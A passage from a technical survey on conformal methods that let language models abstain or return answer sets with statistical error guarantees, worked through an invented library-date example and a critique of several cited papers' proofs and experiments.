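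If 12 is the lowest threshold that meets the limit, the system abstains on the Harrowmere question, because each of the nine samples that gave 1901 matches only eight others.

The guarantee limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. At the chosen threshold, 17% of the answers it gives are wrong. Someone who receives an answer would care more about the 17%, and could easily think the 10% limit applies to the answers given.

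*COIN*, a method Wang, Duan and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. If a threshold lets through *m* calibration answers and *w* of them are wrong, the observed error rate *w*/*m* may be low by luck. COIN replaces it with the standard Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the largest true error rate at which *w* or fewer errors in *m* answers would still have a probability of at least δ. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is below α. On the invented data, with α at 10% and δ at 5%, the threshold is 18 matches, and the system answers 65 of the 199 questions instead of 110.

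The stricter guarantee has drawbacks besides lost answers. With these settings, a threshold that lets through fewer than 29 calibration answers fails even if all of them are right. COIN also assumes that questions are independent draws from one source, which is stronger than exchangeability, and that the error rate does not fall as the threshold loosens, which is usually true but not certain. Under these assumptions, the designer can be 95% confident that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate below the limit. The guarantee for the simple form of conformal abstention holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data, though Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability.

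On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN kept an average of 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers at a 15% error limit, counting any run whose error rate exceeded the limit as zero. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee kept 49%. At a 19% limit, COIN kept every right answer, but the model seems to have been wrong on only about 16.5% of the whole test, so COIN didn't need to withhold any answers.

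*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds a guarantee on how often the model answers, as a safeguard against systems that meet their error limit by refusing nearly everything. Across six datasets, the model's answers were right only 75.0% of the time on average.

Repeated errors do not invalidate these guarantees, because the calibration data contain them too, but they do limit what the guarantees can achieve. If a model makes the same confident mistake on 12% of questions, the only agreement threshold that can bring wrong answers below 10% of all questions is one that makes the system abstain every time. The guarantees also depend on the grader that counted the errors. For long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that their grader made 4 mistakes in 100 hand-checked cases, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points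 higher than the measured one.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can filter a model's answers or try to teach it when to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, using rewards that penalize wrong answers according to a stated threshold.

The filter, a second copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether a given answer was right, worked better. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance was above the threshold. Compared with asking the original model to assess its own answers, the filter raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where the original model's self-assessment let through only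 two answers out of 2,000.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the answering model itself according to the rewards, gave inconsistent results across three runs, partly because the method compares sampled responses to the same question with each other. If none of those responses is an abstention, raising the penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect on what the model learns.

The learned filter did poorly on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those answers wrong, so it scored slightly worse than it would have by always abstaining. Exact-match grading explains some of this, and after a partial human review the score was close to zero. But the filter had learned from trivia questions and was not recalibrated for NQ-Open, and its confidence estimates did not transfer well.

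Models may also have better information about when to abstain than they act on. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models just before they produced their first token. They measured the margin by which the most likely token to begin an answer outscored the most likely token to begin an abstention. This margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of them. Parts of the network that push towards an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while parts that push towards abstaining act later and often too weakly. A small classifier that read these parts directly was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin was.

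The unanswerable questions in that work had no definite answer or came without a document needed to answer them. The Harrowmere question has an answer that the model has only partly learned, so the same signals may be less useful there.

### A limit for any program

For some kinds of question, no program that always halts can both avoid errors and answer everything that has a provable answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, derives this from classical results in logic. A consistent formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others, and leaves the rest undecided. Suppose a program always halted, said "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have long known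 that no such program can do that.

A program could search for a proof or a refutation of a statement, and it would eventually find one if either exists. If neither exists, the search would never end, and no rule for when to give up is right every time. A program that always halts and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

As Imamura says, this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. It has little bearing on a question such as when a library opened, which a finite list of records could settle. For factual questions, which answers a system gives up by abstaining depends on how good its confidence estimates are.

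### What an abstention withholds

People who prefer prediction sets object that abstaining discards information the model has. In Farquhar and colleagues' sotorasib example, if the model abstained, a pharmacologist would not learn that the choice was between just two closely related protein variants.

In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and left the system abstaining on about 30% of questions. The check rejected a correct first response on about 10% of all questions, and the second response should have been right about as often in the rejected cases. Returning both responses instead of abstaining would therefore have offered a right answer on 71% of all questions if the two were always right together, and on about 81% if they never were. So the model had already written a right answer for between a third and two-thirds of the questions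 on which the system abstained.

Supporters of abstention can reply that at least a third of the pairs would contain two wrong answers, and nearly all the others would contain one. Wang, Duan and colleagues argue that wrong candidates severely limit the practical use of sets in general. For example, a program that needs one date for a database can't use two. Abstaining also sometimes withholds little useful information, as GPT-5-mini's poor guesses on SimpleQA showed.

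The objection is strongest when there are few candidates and they are easy to check. Someone with access to the Harrowmere archive could settle the choice between 1901 and 1904 in an afternoon, and would learn more from the two years than from "I don't know". But two conflicting answers may both be wrong. To provide assurance that the set contains the right answer, a designer has to use calibration data to decide which candidates to include, as conformal abstention does to decide when to answer.

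## The view that a model should return a set of answers with a guarantee

Some researchers think a system should return every answer it scores as plausible enough, with the threshold set so that the returned answers fail to include a correct one on no more than an agreed share of questions. Such a system limits its errors by listing more answers when the model is less sure, rather than by answering fewer questions.

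### The argument for sets

The argument has four premises:

1. When a model's top answer is wrong, a right answer may still rank lower down. (Empirical)
2. A set that adds lower-ranked answers to the top one contains a right answer at least as often as the top answer is right. (True by definition)
3. The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. (Empirical)
4. A threshold chosen on calibration data limits how often sets fail, however good or bad the model is. (Mathematical, if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable)

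On this view, a system should return a set of answers whenever its model may be wrong. This also depends on the people and programs that receive the sets being able to use them, which only experiments can test.

There is good evidence that right answers often rank below the top one. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models questions from six collections, including medical and financial ones. In general, a pool of twenty samples contained an admissible answer more often than the model's top answer was right, and the gap grew when the grader demanded a closer match to the reference. Some of the gap may be grading error, because the grader accepted any response with a high enough similarity score, and twenty responses have more chances than one to pass by luck. But Ma and Zhang found a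 gap of nine percentage points on competition mathematics, where answers are exact and lucky passes should be rare.

Li and colleagues also point out that a user who wants a single answer can take the highest-scoring member of the set, so seeing the others is only a minor inconvenience.

### Split conformal prediction

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. This version splits the data in two, using one part to build the model and the other to choose the threshold. A language model is already built, so the designer needs only the second part, the calibration data.

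The method is simplest when every question comes with a complete list of options, as in a multiple-choice exam, because the right answer is then certain to be on the list. Questions whose possible answers nobody can list need extra steps. With a complete list, the designer does the following:

1. Choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), a number that is low when option *y* fits question *x* well according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the option.
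2. Compute the score of the right answer to each of *n* calibration questions.
3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold *q̂*. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the position is greater than *n*, admit every option.
4. For a new question, score every option and return those at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

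If the designer can't see the model's probabilities, each answer's share of the samples can be used instead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example in which a calibration question asks which organ produces insulin. The right option came up in 17 of 20 samples, a share of 0.85, so its score is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

In the Harrowmere question, suppose 1901, 1904, 1899 and 1911 are the only possible years. Each year's score is one minus its share, which gives 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The designer has 99 calibration questions and tolerates failure on 10% of questions, so the threshold is the 90th lowest calibration score ((99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90). If that score is 0.70, the system returns {1901, 1904}. The next table uses invented calibration scores to show how the set changes with the risk level.

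| Risk level α | Position of the threshold | Threshold | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80th | 0.50 | Empty |
| 0.10 | 90th | 0.70 | {1901, 1904} |
| 0.05 | 95th | 0.85 | {1899, 1901, 1904} |
| 0.01 | 99th | 0.95 | All four years |

At a risk level below 0.01, the position would be 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the system would have to return every option for every question. Stricter guarantees therefore need more calibration data.

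### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

The proof, like the one for conformal abstention, treats the new question as one more member of the calibration data. Let *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>n</sub>* be the calibration scores and *S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> the unknown score of the right answer to the new question. Let *k* be the position of the threshold, so that *q̂* is the *k*-th lowest calibration score. The set contains the right answer exactly when *S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ≤ *q̂*.

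Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Because the questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. It falls below *q̂* exactly when it is among the *k* lowest. So

$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions there are 100 possible positions for the new score, and 90 of them put the right answer in the set.

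Scores based on twenty samples often tie, since they can take only 21 different values. Angelopoulos and colleagues deal with ties by comparing the new score with *Q*, the *k*-th lowest of all *n* + 1 scores, including the new one. Adding a score to a list cannot raise its *k*-th lowest value, so *Q* ≤ *q̂*, and a new score at or below *Q* is also at or below *q̂*. If the new score is above *Q*, removing it from the list leaves the *k*-th lowest value unchanged, so *q̂* equals *Q* and the new score is above *q̂* too. The right answer is therefore in the set exactly when its score is at or below *Q*. At least *k* of the *n* + 1 scores are at or below *Q*, and each score is equally likely to be one of them, so the set contains the right answer with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1), and ties can only increase it.

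The proof assumes nothing about the model, which could be overconfident or wrong most of the time. But it requires the designer to fix the score before looking at the calibration answers. A designer who tries several scores on the calibration questions and keeps the one with the smallest sets can no longer rely on the proof.

Coverage of 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a formula for how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. By that formula, the standard deviation of coverage at a 90% target is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration questions and about 1 point with 999.

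### How the score affects the size of sets

Every score gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with scores that are pure noise. Suppose a program ignores the model and gives each option a random number between 0 and 1. At a 90% target the threshold will be close to 0.9, so every option, right or wrong, has about a 90% chance of entering the set. This meets the coverage target, but sets for four-option questions contain 3.6 options on average, and about two-thirds of them contain all four (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66). With random scores, the average share of options in a set equals the target coverage, which is a useful baseline for judging real sets.

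Designers have several sensible scores to choose from. The table shows three of them for the Harrowmere question.

| Year | One minus share | Cumulative share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1904 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1899 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1911 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4 |

The cumulative score adds up the shares from the top answer down to the candidate. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, a designer could skip calibration and list answers until their shares reached 90%. With an overconfident model, that list would omit the correct answer too often, so the designer uses the calibration data to work out how much further down to go. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, using one minus the probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to omit the correct answer more often than they should on hard groups of questions. The cumulative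 score is meant to prevent this.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines a score based on rank alone, so the threshold is also a rank. If the threshold is 2, the set for every question contains the two most common answers, whether the samples split nineteen to one or ten to ten. Coverage is still valid, but set size no longer shows which questions are hard. Whether set size reflects uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of score.

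Li and colleagues built their score from several measures of confidence and agreement. When they removed parts of the score, coverage stayed broadly the same, but the average set size changed noticeably.

### Multiple-choice experiments

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, was the first work of its kind with language models. They tested LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options. Each option's score was one minus the probability the model gave its letter, averaged over ten prompts. They randomly split each subject's questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. At a 90% coverage target, the average set size ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. At 80%, these fell to 1.6 and 3.2.

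In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) tested three newer open models on questions with 4, 10 or 15 options, with a coverage target of 95%. They also trained a small neural network, on questions outside the calibration data, to produce scores that keep the sets small. On MMLU with 15 options, the learned score cut Gemma-2's average set from 11.71 options to 10.04, while coverage stayed at 94.58%. The learned score gave significantly smaller sets in 23 of the 27 combinations of model, test and number of options. Coverage also fell significantly in six of those 23, but each time from a level at or above the target.

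Better scores shrink the answer sets less when a question has few options. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), a refined score reduced a small LLaMA model's average set from 2.87 options to 2.75 on marketing questions and from 3.42 to 3.31 on clinical knowledge questions.

These methods need the model's probabilities. For closed models in the GPT family, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses the probabilities that the company's interface reports for the most likely tokens. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, used a method that needs only the sampled text. They drew twenty samples per question from six open models on four benchmarks and used the share of samples that gave each answer in place of its probability. Over 100 random splits, the average share of sets without the right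 answer stayed within the chosen risk level in all eight subjects they checked, and more accurate models had smaller sets.

Samples seem to work about as well as the model's own probabilities. Yang and Liu measured how well entropy separates right from wrong answers on MMLU, and the average AUROC was 0.673 with sample shares and 0.661 with the model's probabilities. Their printed formula for the threshold wrongly rounds the position down, so with 100 calibration questions and a 90% target, the guarantee would be only 90/101, or 89.1%.

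*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) compared Qwen, a general-purpose model, with Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, risk level and type of probability, but the sets were often large. The next table gives the average share of the options that the sets contained in this and some of the earlier experiments.

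| Test | Model | Target coverage | Share of options in the average set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU marketing | LLaMA-13B | 90% | 60% |
| MMLU formal logic | LLaMA-13B | 90% | ≈93% |
| MMLU, 15 options, ordinary score | Gemma-2 | 95% | 78% |
| MMLU, 15 options, learned score | Gemma-2 | 95% | 67% |
| Choosing a software tool, 4 options | Phi-3 | 95% | 27% |
| Medicine, English | Qwen | 90% | 63% |
| Medicine, Arabic | Qwen | 90% | 78% |
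| Medicine, English | Jais | 90% | 86% |
| Medicine, Arabic | Jais | 90% | 89% |

Random scores would produce sets containing a share of the options equal to the target coverage. By that standard, LLaMA-13B's probabilities were almost useless for narrowing down formal logic questions, as were Jais's for medical questions in either language. Phi-3's sets for choosing a tool contained close to 25% of the options, or one in four, because the model chose the right tool 93% of the time on its own.

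The coverage figures are less informative than the set sizes. When researchers split one collection of questions at random, the calibration and test questions are exchangeable by design, so the theorem already gives the expected average coverage. A different result would have suggested a programming error. When the calibration questions come from a different subject than the test questions, exchangeability can fail and coverage can drop. Coverage fell to about 83% in one such test by Kumar and colleagues, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reports pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90% for each of 16 models.

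### What the size of a set shows

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, set size was a good signal of uncertainty. In every subject, the larger the set, the less often the model's top answer was right. When a set had only one option, that option was right close to 90% of the time in most subjects, much more often than the top answer was across all questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest using set size as a filter. For example, a disease-screening program could send questions with large sets to a person for review.

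However, a small set is not always safe, because the set is also small when the model repeats the same error in every sample. Set sizes are comparable only at the same risk level. For example, the Harrowmere set grows from two years to three when α drops from 0.10 to 0.05, with no change in the model or its samples.

An empty set means that no option reached the level of support that right answers usually had in the calibration data. It always misses the right answer, because one of the options must be right. Empty sets are most common when the target coverage is lower than the model's accuracy. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 95% of questions and the designer asks for 90% coverage. When no scores tie, coverage can exceed the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration questions, so with 999 questions it is at most 90.1%. The sets must therefore leave out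 a right top answer on at least 4.9% of questions. If the score is one minus the probability, the top answer is always the first to enter a set, so any set that leaves it out is empty.

The designer can avoid empty sets by choosing a lower α or by adding the top answer to every empty set, which can only raise coverage. The system could also show an empty set as "I don't know", though an empty set means only that no answer met the threshold. The model may still have a clear favourite that falls just short, as 1901 does in the Harrowmere example at α = 0.20.

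A full set has the opposite problem, because it always contains the right answer but rules nothing out. A program could achieve 90% coverage without a model by returning every option on a random 90% of questions and none on the rest. Full sets also account for some of the coverage of real systems. On the English medical questions, 23% of Qwen's sets had one option and 25% had all four. Coverage was 90.5% overall, but about 87% on the questions where the set wasn't full.

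Sets of intermediate size can help a model give a better single answer. Vishwakarma and colleagues asked the model each question again, listing only the options in its set. They kept the original answer if the set was empty, had one option or had all of them, because asking again would add nothing. With ordinary scores, accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 combinations, nine of them significantly, and none of the drops was significant. The largest gain was from 81.4% to 87.9%, for a model choosing among 15 software tools. On MMLU with four options, no model improved meaningfully.

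Even with a complete list of options, sets can be too large to be useful. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, built sets of possible next tokens from the 256,000-token vocabulary of a small model, Gemma-2B. Coverage was 91.2% against a 90% target, but the average set had 847 tokens, which is only 0.3% of the vocabulary but far more than anyone would want to read.

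Kotla and Kotla reduced the average set size to 4.3 tokens by removing tokens that the model almost never uses and concentrating the probabilities on the most likely ones. Coverage was then 89.7%, close to the target, but they had used the calibration questions to decide how strongly to concentrate the probabilities, so the proof no longer strictly applies. For the text "The capital of France is", the shorter set contained "Paris", which answers the question, and "the", "a" and "located", which only continue the sentence.

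## Building a set when the possible answers cannot be listed

Unlike a multiple-choice question, an open question has no complete list of possible answers, so the system must sample candidates from the model, and the prediction set can contain only those candidates. If 1904 never appears among the twenty Harrowmere samples, there has been a sampling failure, and no threshold can put 1904 in the set.

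In ordinary split conformal prediction, the system should return every possible answer when the calibration data require a threshold above every score. With an open question, it can return at most the candidates it has sampled, so this step fails if none of them is correct.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated the sampling procedure. Their system draws one response at a time. It rejects the response if the model assigns it too low a probability or if it closely resembles one already in the set. Otherwise, it adds the response and scores the whole set, for example by summing the probabilities of the members. It stops when the score is high enough or after 20 samples.

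If a designer knew the chance *p* that any one sample is right, the system could stop after *k* samples, where *k* is the smallest number for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≤ α. For the Harrowmere question, where the model gives 1904 with probability 30%, seven samples would be enough at a risk level of α = 10% (0.7<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.08). Nobody knows *p* for a new question, so Quach and colleagues use calibration data to choose three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping.

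For each combination of thresholds, the designer counts the calibration questions whose set contains no admissible answer. If there are *w* of them among *n* questions, the combination passes when

$$P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le w) \le \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were α. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so a multiple-testing procedure keeps the probability of passing any bad combination below δ. With confidence 1 − δ, the chosen thresholds then give coverage of at least 1 − α. Like COIN's guarantee, this is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, but it requires the questions to be independent draws from one source.

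The stronger guarantee allows fewer failures. With 1,000 calibration questions, α at 10% and δ at 5%, a single combination passes with at most 84 failures, while the averaged guarantee would allow 99.

In 2023 Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. An early model, LLaMA-13B, answered the trivia questions. On these, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over risk levels, less than half as large as those from keeping the first *k* samples.

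The method cannot achieve some risk levels because it is limited to 20 samples. Quach and colleagues note that the lowest achievable level is the failure rate of a system that keeps all 20. If the target is lower than that, no combination of thresholds passes, and the method returns nothing for any question.

### Calibrating on successes only

Several later methods assume that every candidate pool contains an admissible answer. According to *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ConU (2024) makes this assumption. TRON (2025), which also calibrates the number of samples, makes it too. Real calibration data violate the assumption, so designers discard the questions for which no sampled answer was admissible and set the threshold with the rest.

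Suppose a model's samples include no right answer for 76 of 1,000 calibration questions, and the designer calibrates on the other 924 for 95% coverage. The 95% then applies only to new questions for which the samples include a right answer. If these make up 92.4% of all questions, overall coverage is about 0.924 × 0.95, or 88%. The narrower guarantee is valid, but users can't check whether it covers their question.

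*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds the reference answer to the pool of sampled answers whenever the model has not sampled it. On trivia questions with Llama-2-7B and a coverage target of 75%, this gave 74.5% coverage with an average reported set size of 1.47, compared with 2.26 for Conformal Language Modeling. The method is a reasonable way to study how uncertain a model is about questions with known answers, but it can't produce sets for users, because their questions don't come with reference answers. The coverage figure may also be too favourable, because reference answers were added to the test pools.

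*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) takes a sounder approach by keeping the failed questions and giving them an infinite nonconformity score. With 1,000 calibration questions and α at 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. If only 924 scores are finite, the threshold is infinite, and the designer learns that the model and sampling budget can't meet the target.

### Predicting how many samples a question needs

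Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, turned the problem into predicting how many samples it takes to get an admissible answer from the model. They counted the samples for each calibration question and recorded 26 if none of the first 25 was admissible.

For a new question, a separate predictor uses only the question to estimate *p*, the chance that one sample will be right. The number of samples needed, *k*, is the smallest that satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≤ α. Conformal prediction then adds a correction based on how far these estimates of *k* fell short on the calibration questions. For example, if *p* is 30% and α is 10%, the formula gives seven samples, and a correction of four raises this to eleven. The system returns all the distinct responses it draws, but abstains if the corrected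 number of samples exceeds 25.

Unlike Conformal Language Modeling, this method can return no set for one question and still answer the next. This matters when the allowed error rate, α, is close to the model's own failure rate. GPT-4o-mini gave a right answer within 25 samples on about 85% of problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, so sets drawn from those samples must fail about 15% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling found no valid thresholds until α reached 20%, and did not find them reliably until 25%. The best version of the new method, which estimates difficulty from the internal activations of a small model, produced some sets at lower values of α.

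However, the guarantee counts an abstention as a success, because it treats abstaining as returning a set that contains every possible answer. Shahrokhi and colleagues report that, at a risk level of about 10%, at least 45% of all questions on three of their four main benchmarks received a finite set with a right answer. Abstentions could account for much of the remaining coverage.

### Leaving room for an unseen answer

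In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) build sets that can include a label, "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not given. Including this label makes any coverage target achievable, because a set such as {1901, 1904, Everything Else} is certain to cover the right year. They aim first to use the label as rarely as possible, and then to keep the sets small, within a fixed average number of samples.

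To judge when the label is necessary, they estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. The estimate uses the idea from Turing that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays. If *t* samples include *N*<sub>1</sub> answers that appeared once and *N*<sub>2</sub> that appeared twice, then

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{t}, \qquad \text{reduction from one more sample} \approx \frac{2N_2}{t^2}$$

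No year appeared just once in the Harrowmere samples, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If the two samples that gave 1911 had given two different years instead, the estimate would be 2/20, or 10%. The system uses the second formula to decide when to stop. One year appeared twice, so another sample would reduce the missing mass by about 2/400, or half a percentage point. The system continues while the expected reduction is large, so it takes more samples for questions where they are likely to help.

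A sampled candidate's nonconformity score is one minus its estimated probability. The score for the label Everything Else is two minus the missing mass. Since the missing mass is at most 1, a set can include this label only if the threshold is at least 1. As the threshold rises, the label enters first on questions with a high missing mass.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling, to which they added the same label. They used two small open models and 250 to 300 questions per test. A set with the label always counts as covering the answer. Subtracting the share of these sets from total coverage therefore gives the share of questions whose set contains a right answer and doesn't have the label.

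| Test | Target coverage | Label used, Conformal Language Modeling | Label used, missing-mass method | Right answer without the label, Conformal Language Modeling | Right answer without the label, missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 7% | 18% | 54% |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 16% | 23% | 79% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 25% | 36% | 46% |

The missing-mass method gives more useful sets on all three tests, though the improvement is much smaller on dates. Like semantic entropy, it can't detect an error repeated in every sample, because the estimated missing mass is then zero. Calibration still makes overall coverage valid, but the label may appear on the wrong questions.

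### The lowest achievable risk

Without such a label, the risk cannot fall below the rate of sampling failures. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments provided some of the evidence that right answers often rank below the top one, designed their method around this limit.

Let a larger threshold λ admit more candidates, and let *w*(λ) be the number of calibration questions whose set has no admissible answer, for whatever reason. The designer picks the smallest λ for which

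$$\frac{w(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The rule for conformal abstention has the same form. Both are examples of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other bounded losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. A strict enough threshold for abstention always brings *w* down to zero, because the system then gives no answers, whereas even the most generous threshold for sets leaves *w* equal to the number of sampling failures.

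If sampling fails on 76 of 1,000 calibration questions, the lowest risk level the rule can accept is 77/1,001, or about 7.7%. A risk level of 5% would allow at most 49 failures, so the designer cannot reach it by changing how the candidates are scored. A risk level of 10% would allow 99, so the threshold could remove the right answer on up to 23 more questions. To reach 5%, the designer has to draw more samples or use a better model.

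Li and colleagues state a slightly lower floor, the number of failures divided by *n* + 1, which is 76/1,001 or 7.59% here. A risk level of 7.6% meets their stated condition, but no threshold satisfies their rule at that level, because the rule requires at least 7.69%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* gives the same floor, which is always too low by 1/(*n* + 1). That gap is negligible with the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues used in most tests, but it would be a full percentage point with 99.

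### Repairing the proof

Li and colleagues' proof has a gap. It sets the expected loss on the new question equal to the average loss over all *n* + 1 questions at the chosen threshold, where the loss is 1 if a set fails and 0 otherwise. But the expected loss is a fixed number, and the average changes with the data. Averaging over possible datasets doesn't fix the problem, because the designer fitted the threshold to the calibration questions without seeing the new one.

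The standard argument for conformal risk control avoids this with a second threshold, as in the proof for conformal abstention. Let λ* be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 questions is at most α. Exchangeability keeps the expected loss on the new question at λ* to at most α. The designer's threshold λ̂ comes from a rule that counts the new question as a failure, so it is at least as large as λ*. Larger sets can't fail more often, which gives

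$$E[\ell_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \;\le\; E[\ell_{n+1}(\lambda^*)] \;=\; E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell_i(\lambda^*)\right] \;\le\; \alpha$$

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on question *i*. The theorem therefore survives, with one qualification about targets close to the floor.

The designer estimates the floor from calibration data, so the estimate may be too low by chance. Suppose sampling fails on 8% of all questions and the risk level is 7.7%. About a third of calibration sets with 1,000 questions would have 76 or fewer failures and pass, yet every set-building rule would still fail at least 8% of the time. The guarantee holds on average only because the average includes calibration sets on which the designer finds no threshold and gives up. A designer working near the floor should leave a margin or use a method with an explicit δ.

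### Twenty samples against one answer

Li and colleagues tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using 4,000 questions from each of six datasets. Over 100 random splits, coverage usually missed the target when the risk level was below the floor, and met or nearly met the target when the risk level was above it. In their test on trivia questions, using a tenth of the questions for calibration instead of half made little difference.

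A pool of twenty samples would beat the model's best single answer even if the model knew almost nothing, so the reported gap between them does not come from a like-for-like comparison. Suppose a model knows only the decade in which a library opened and picks a year from it at random. One answer is right 10% of the time. Twenty samples include the right year 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), but a user who received them would typically see most of the years in the decade.

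A lenient grader widens the gap. If it wrongly accepted each bad response 1% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of twenty bad responses 18% of the time. In practice, responses to the same question resemble each other, so the effect would probably be smaller.

Li and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a user can always take the highest-scoring member of a set. But then single-answer accuracy should be compared with how often that member is right, not how often the pool contains a right answer. A separate test should compare the extra candidates with a list of the same length made in a simpler way. Quach and colleagues come closer to this by comparing calibrated sets with the first *k* samples, and the calibrated sets had a clear advantage on trivia questions.

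### Splitting the failures in two

A set can fail because the pool had no admissible answer, or because the threshold removed every admissible answer the pool had. Hu and colleagues measure these separately. If *p*<sub>sample</sub> is the chance of a sampling failure and *p*<sub>select</sub> is the chance that the threshold removes the right answers when there are some, then

$$P(\text{set fails}) = p_{\text{sample}} + (1-p_{\text{sample}})\,p_{\text{select}}$$

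For example, if the two rates are 7.6% and 5%, sets fail 12.2% of the time. A designer can use the split to decide what to work on, because more samples or a better model can reduce the first kind of failure, while a better nonconformity score can reduce only the second.

Hu and colleagues estimate *p*<sub>sample</sub> as (failures + 1)/(*n* + 1), which averages at least the true rate over calibration sets. To control *p*<sub>select</sub>, they set a threshold using every calibration question. Each question's score is one minus the share of its samples that agree with the reference answer, so the score is 1 if none agree.

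This second step assumes more than ordinary exchangeability. When sampling succeeds on a new question, the score of the best admissible sample must be exchangeable with the scores of all the calibration questions, including those on which sampling failed. Strictly, this is false if sampling failed on any calibration question, because failed questions score 1 and an answer in the pool always scores less than 1.

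The error is conservative because extra scores of 1 can raise the threshold but cannot lower it, so every set is at least as large as it would be if the designer had discarded the failures. Hu and colleagues give this argument as their second justification, and it is more convincing than their first.

Their bound on total failures is looser than it needs to be because it adds sampling failures that have already raised the threshold. With 76 sampling failures in 1,000 and α at 10%, the tighter of the two published bounds is 10% + 0.9 × 7.7%, or 16.9%. But with this score, Li and colleagues' rule would pick the same threshold, and that rule keeps total failures to at most 10%.

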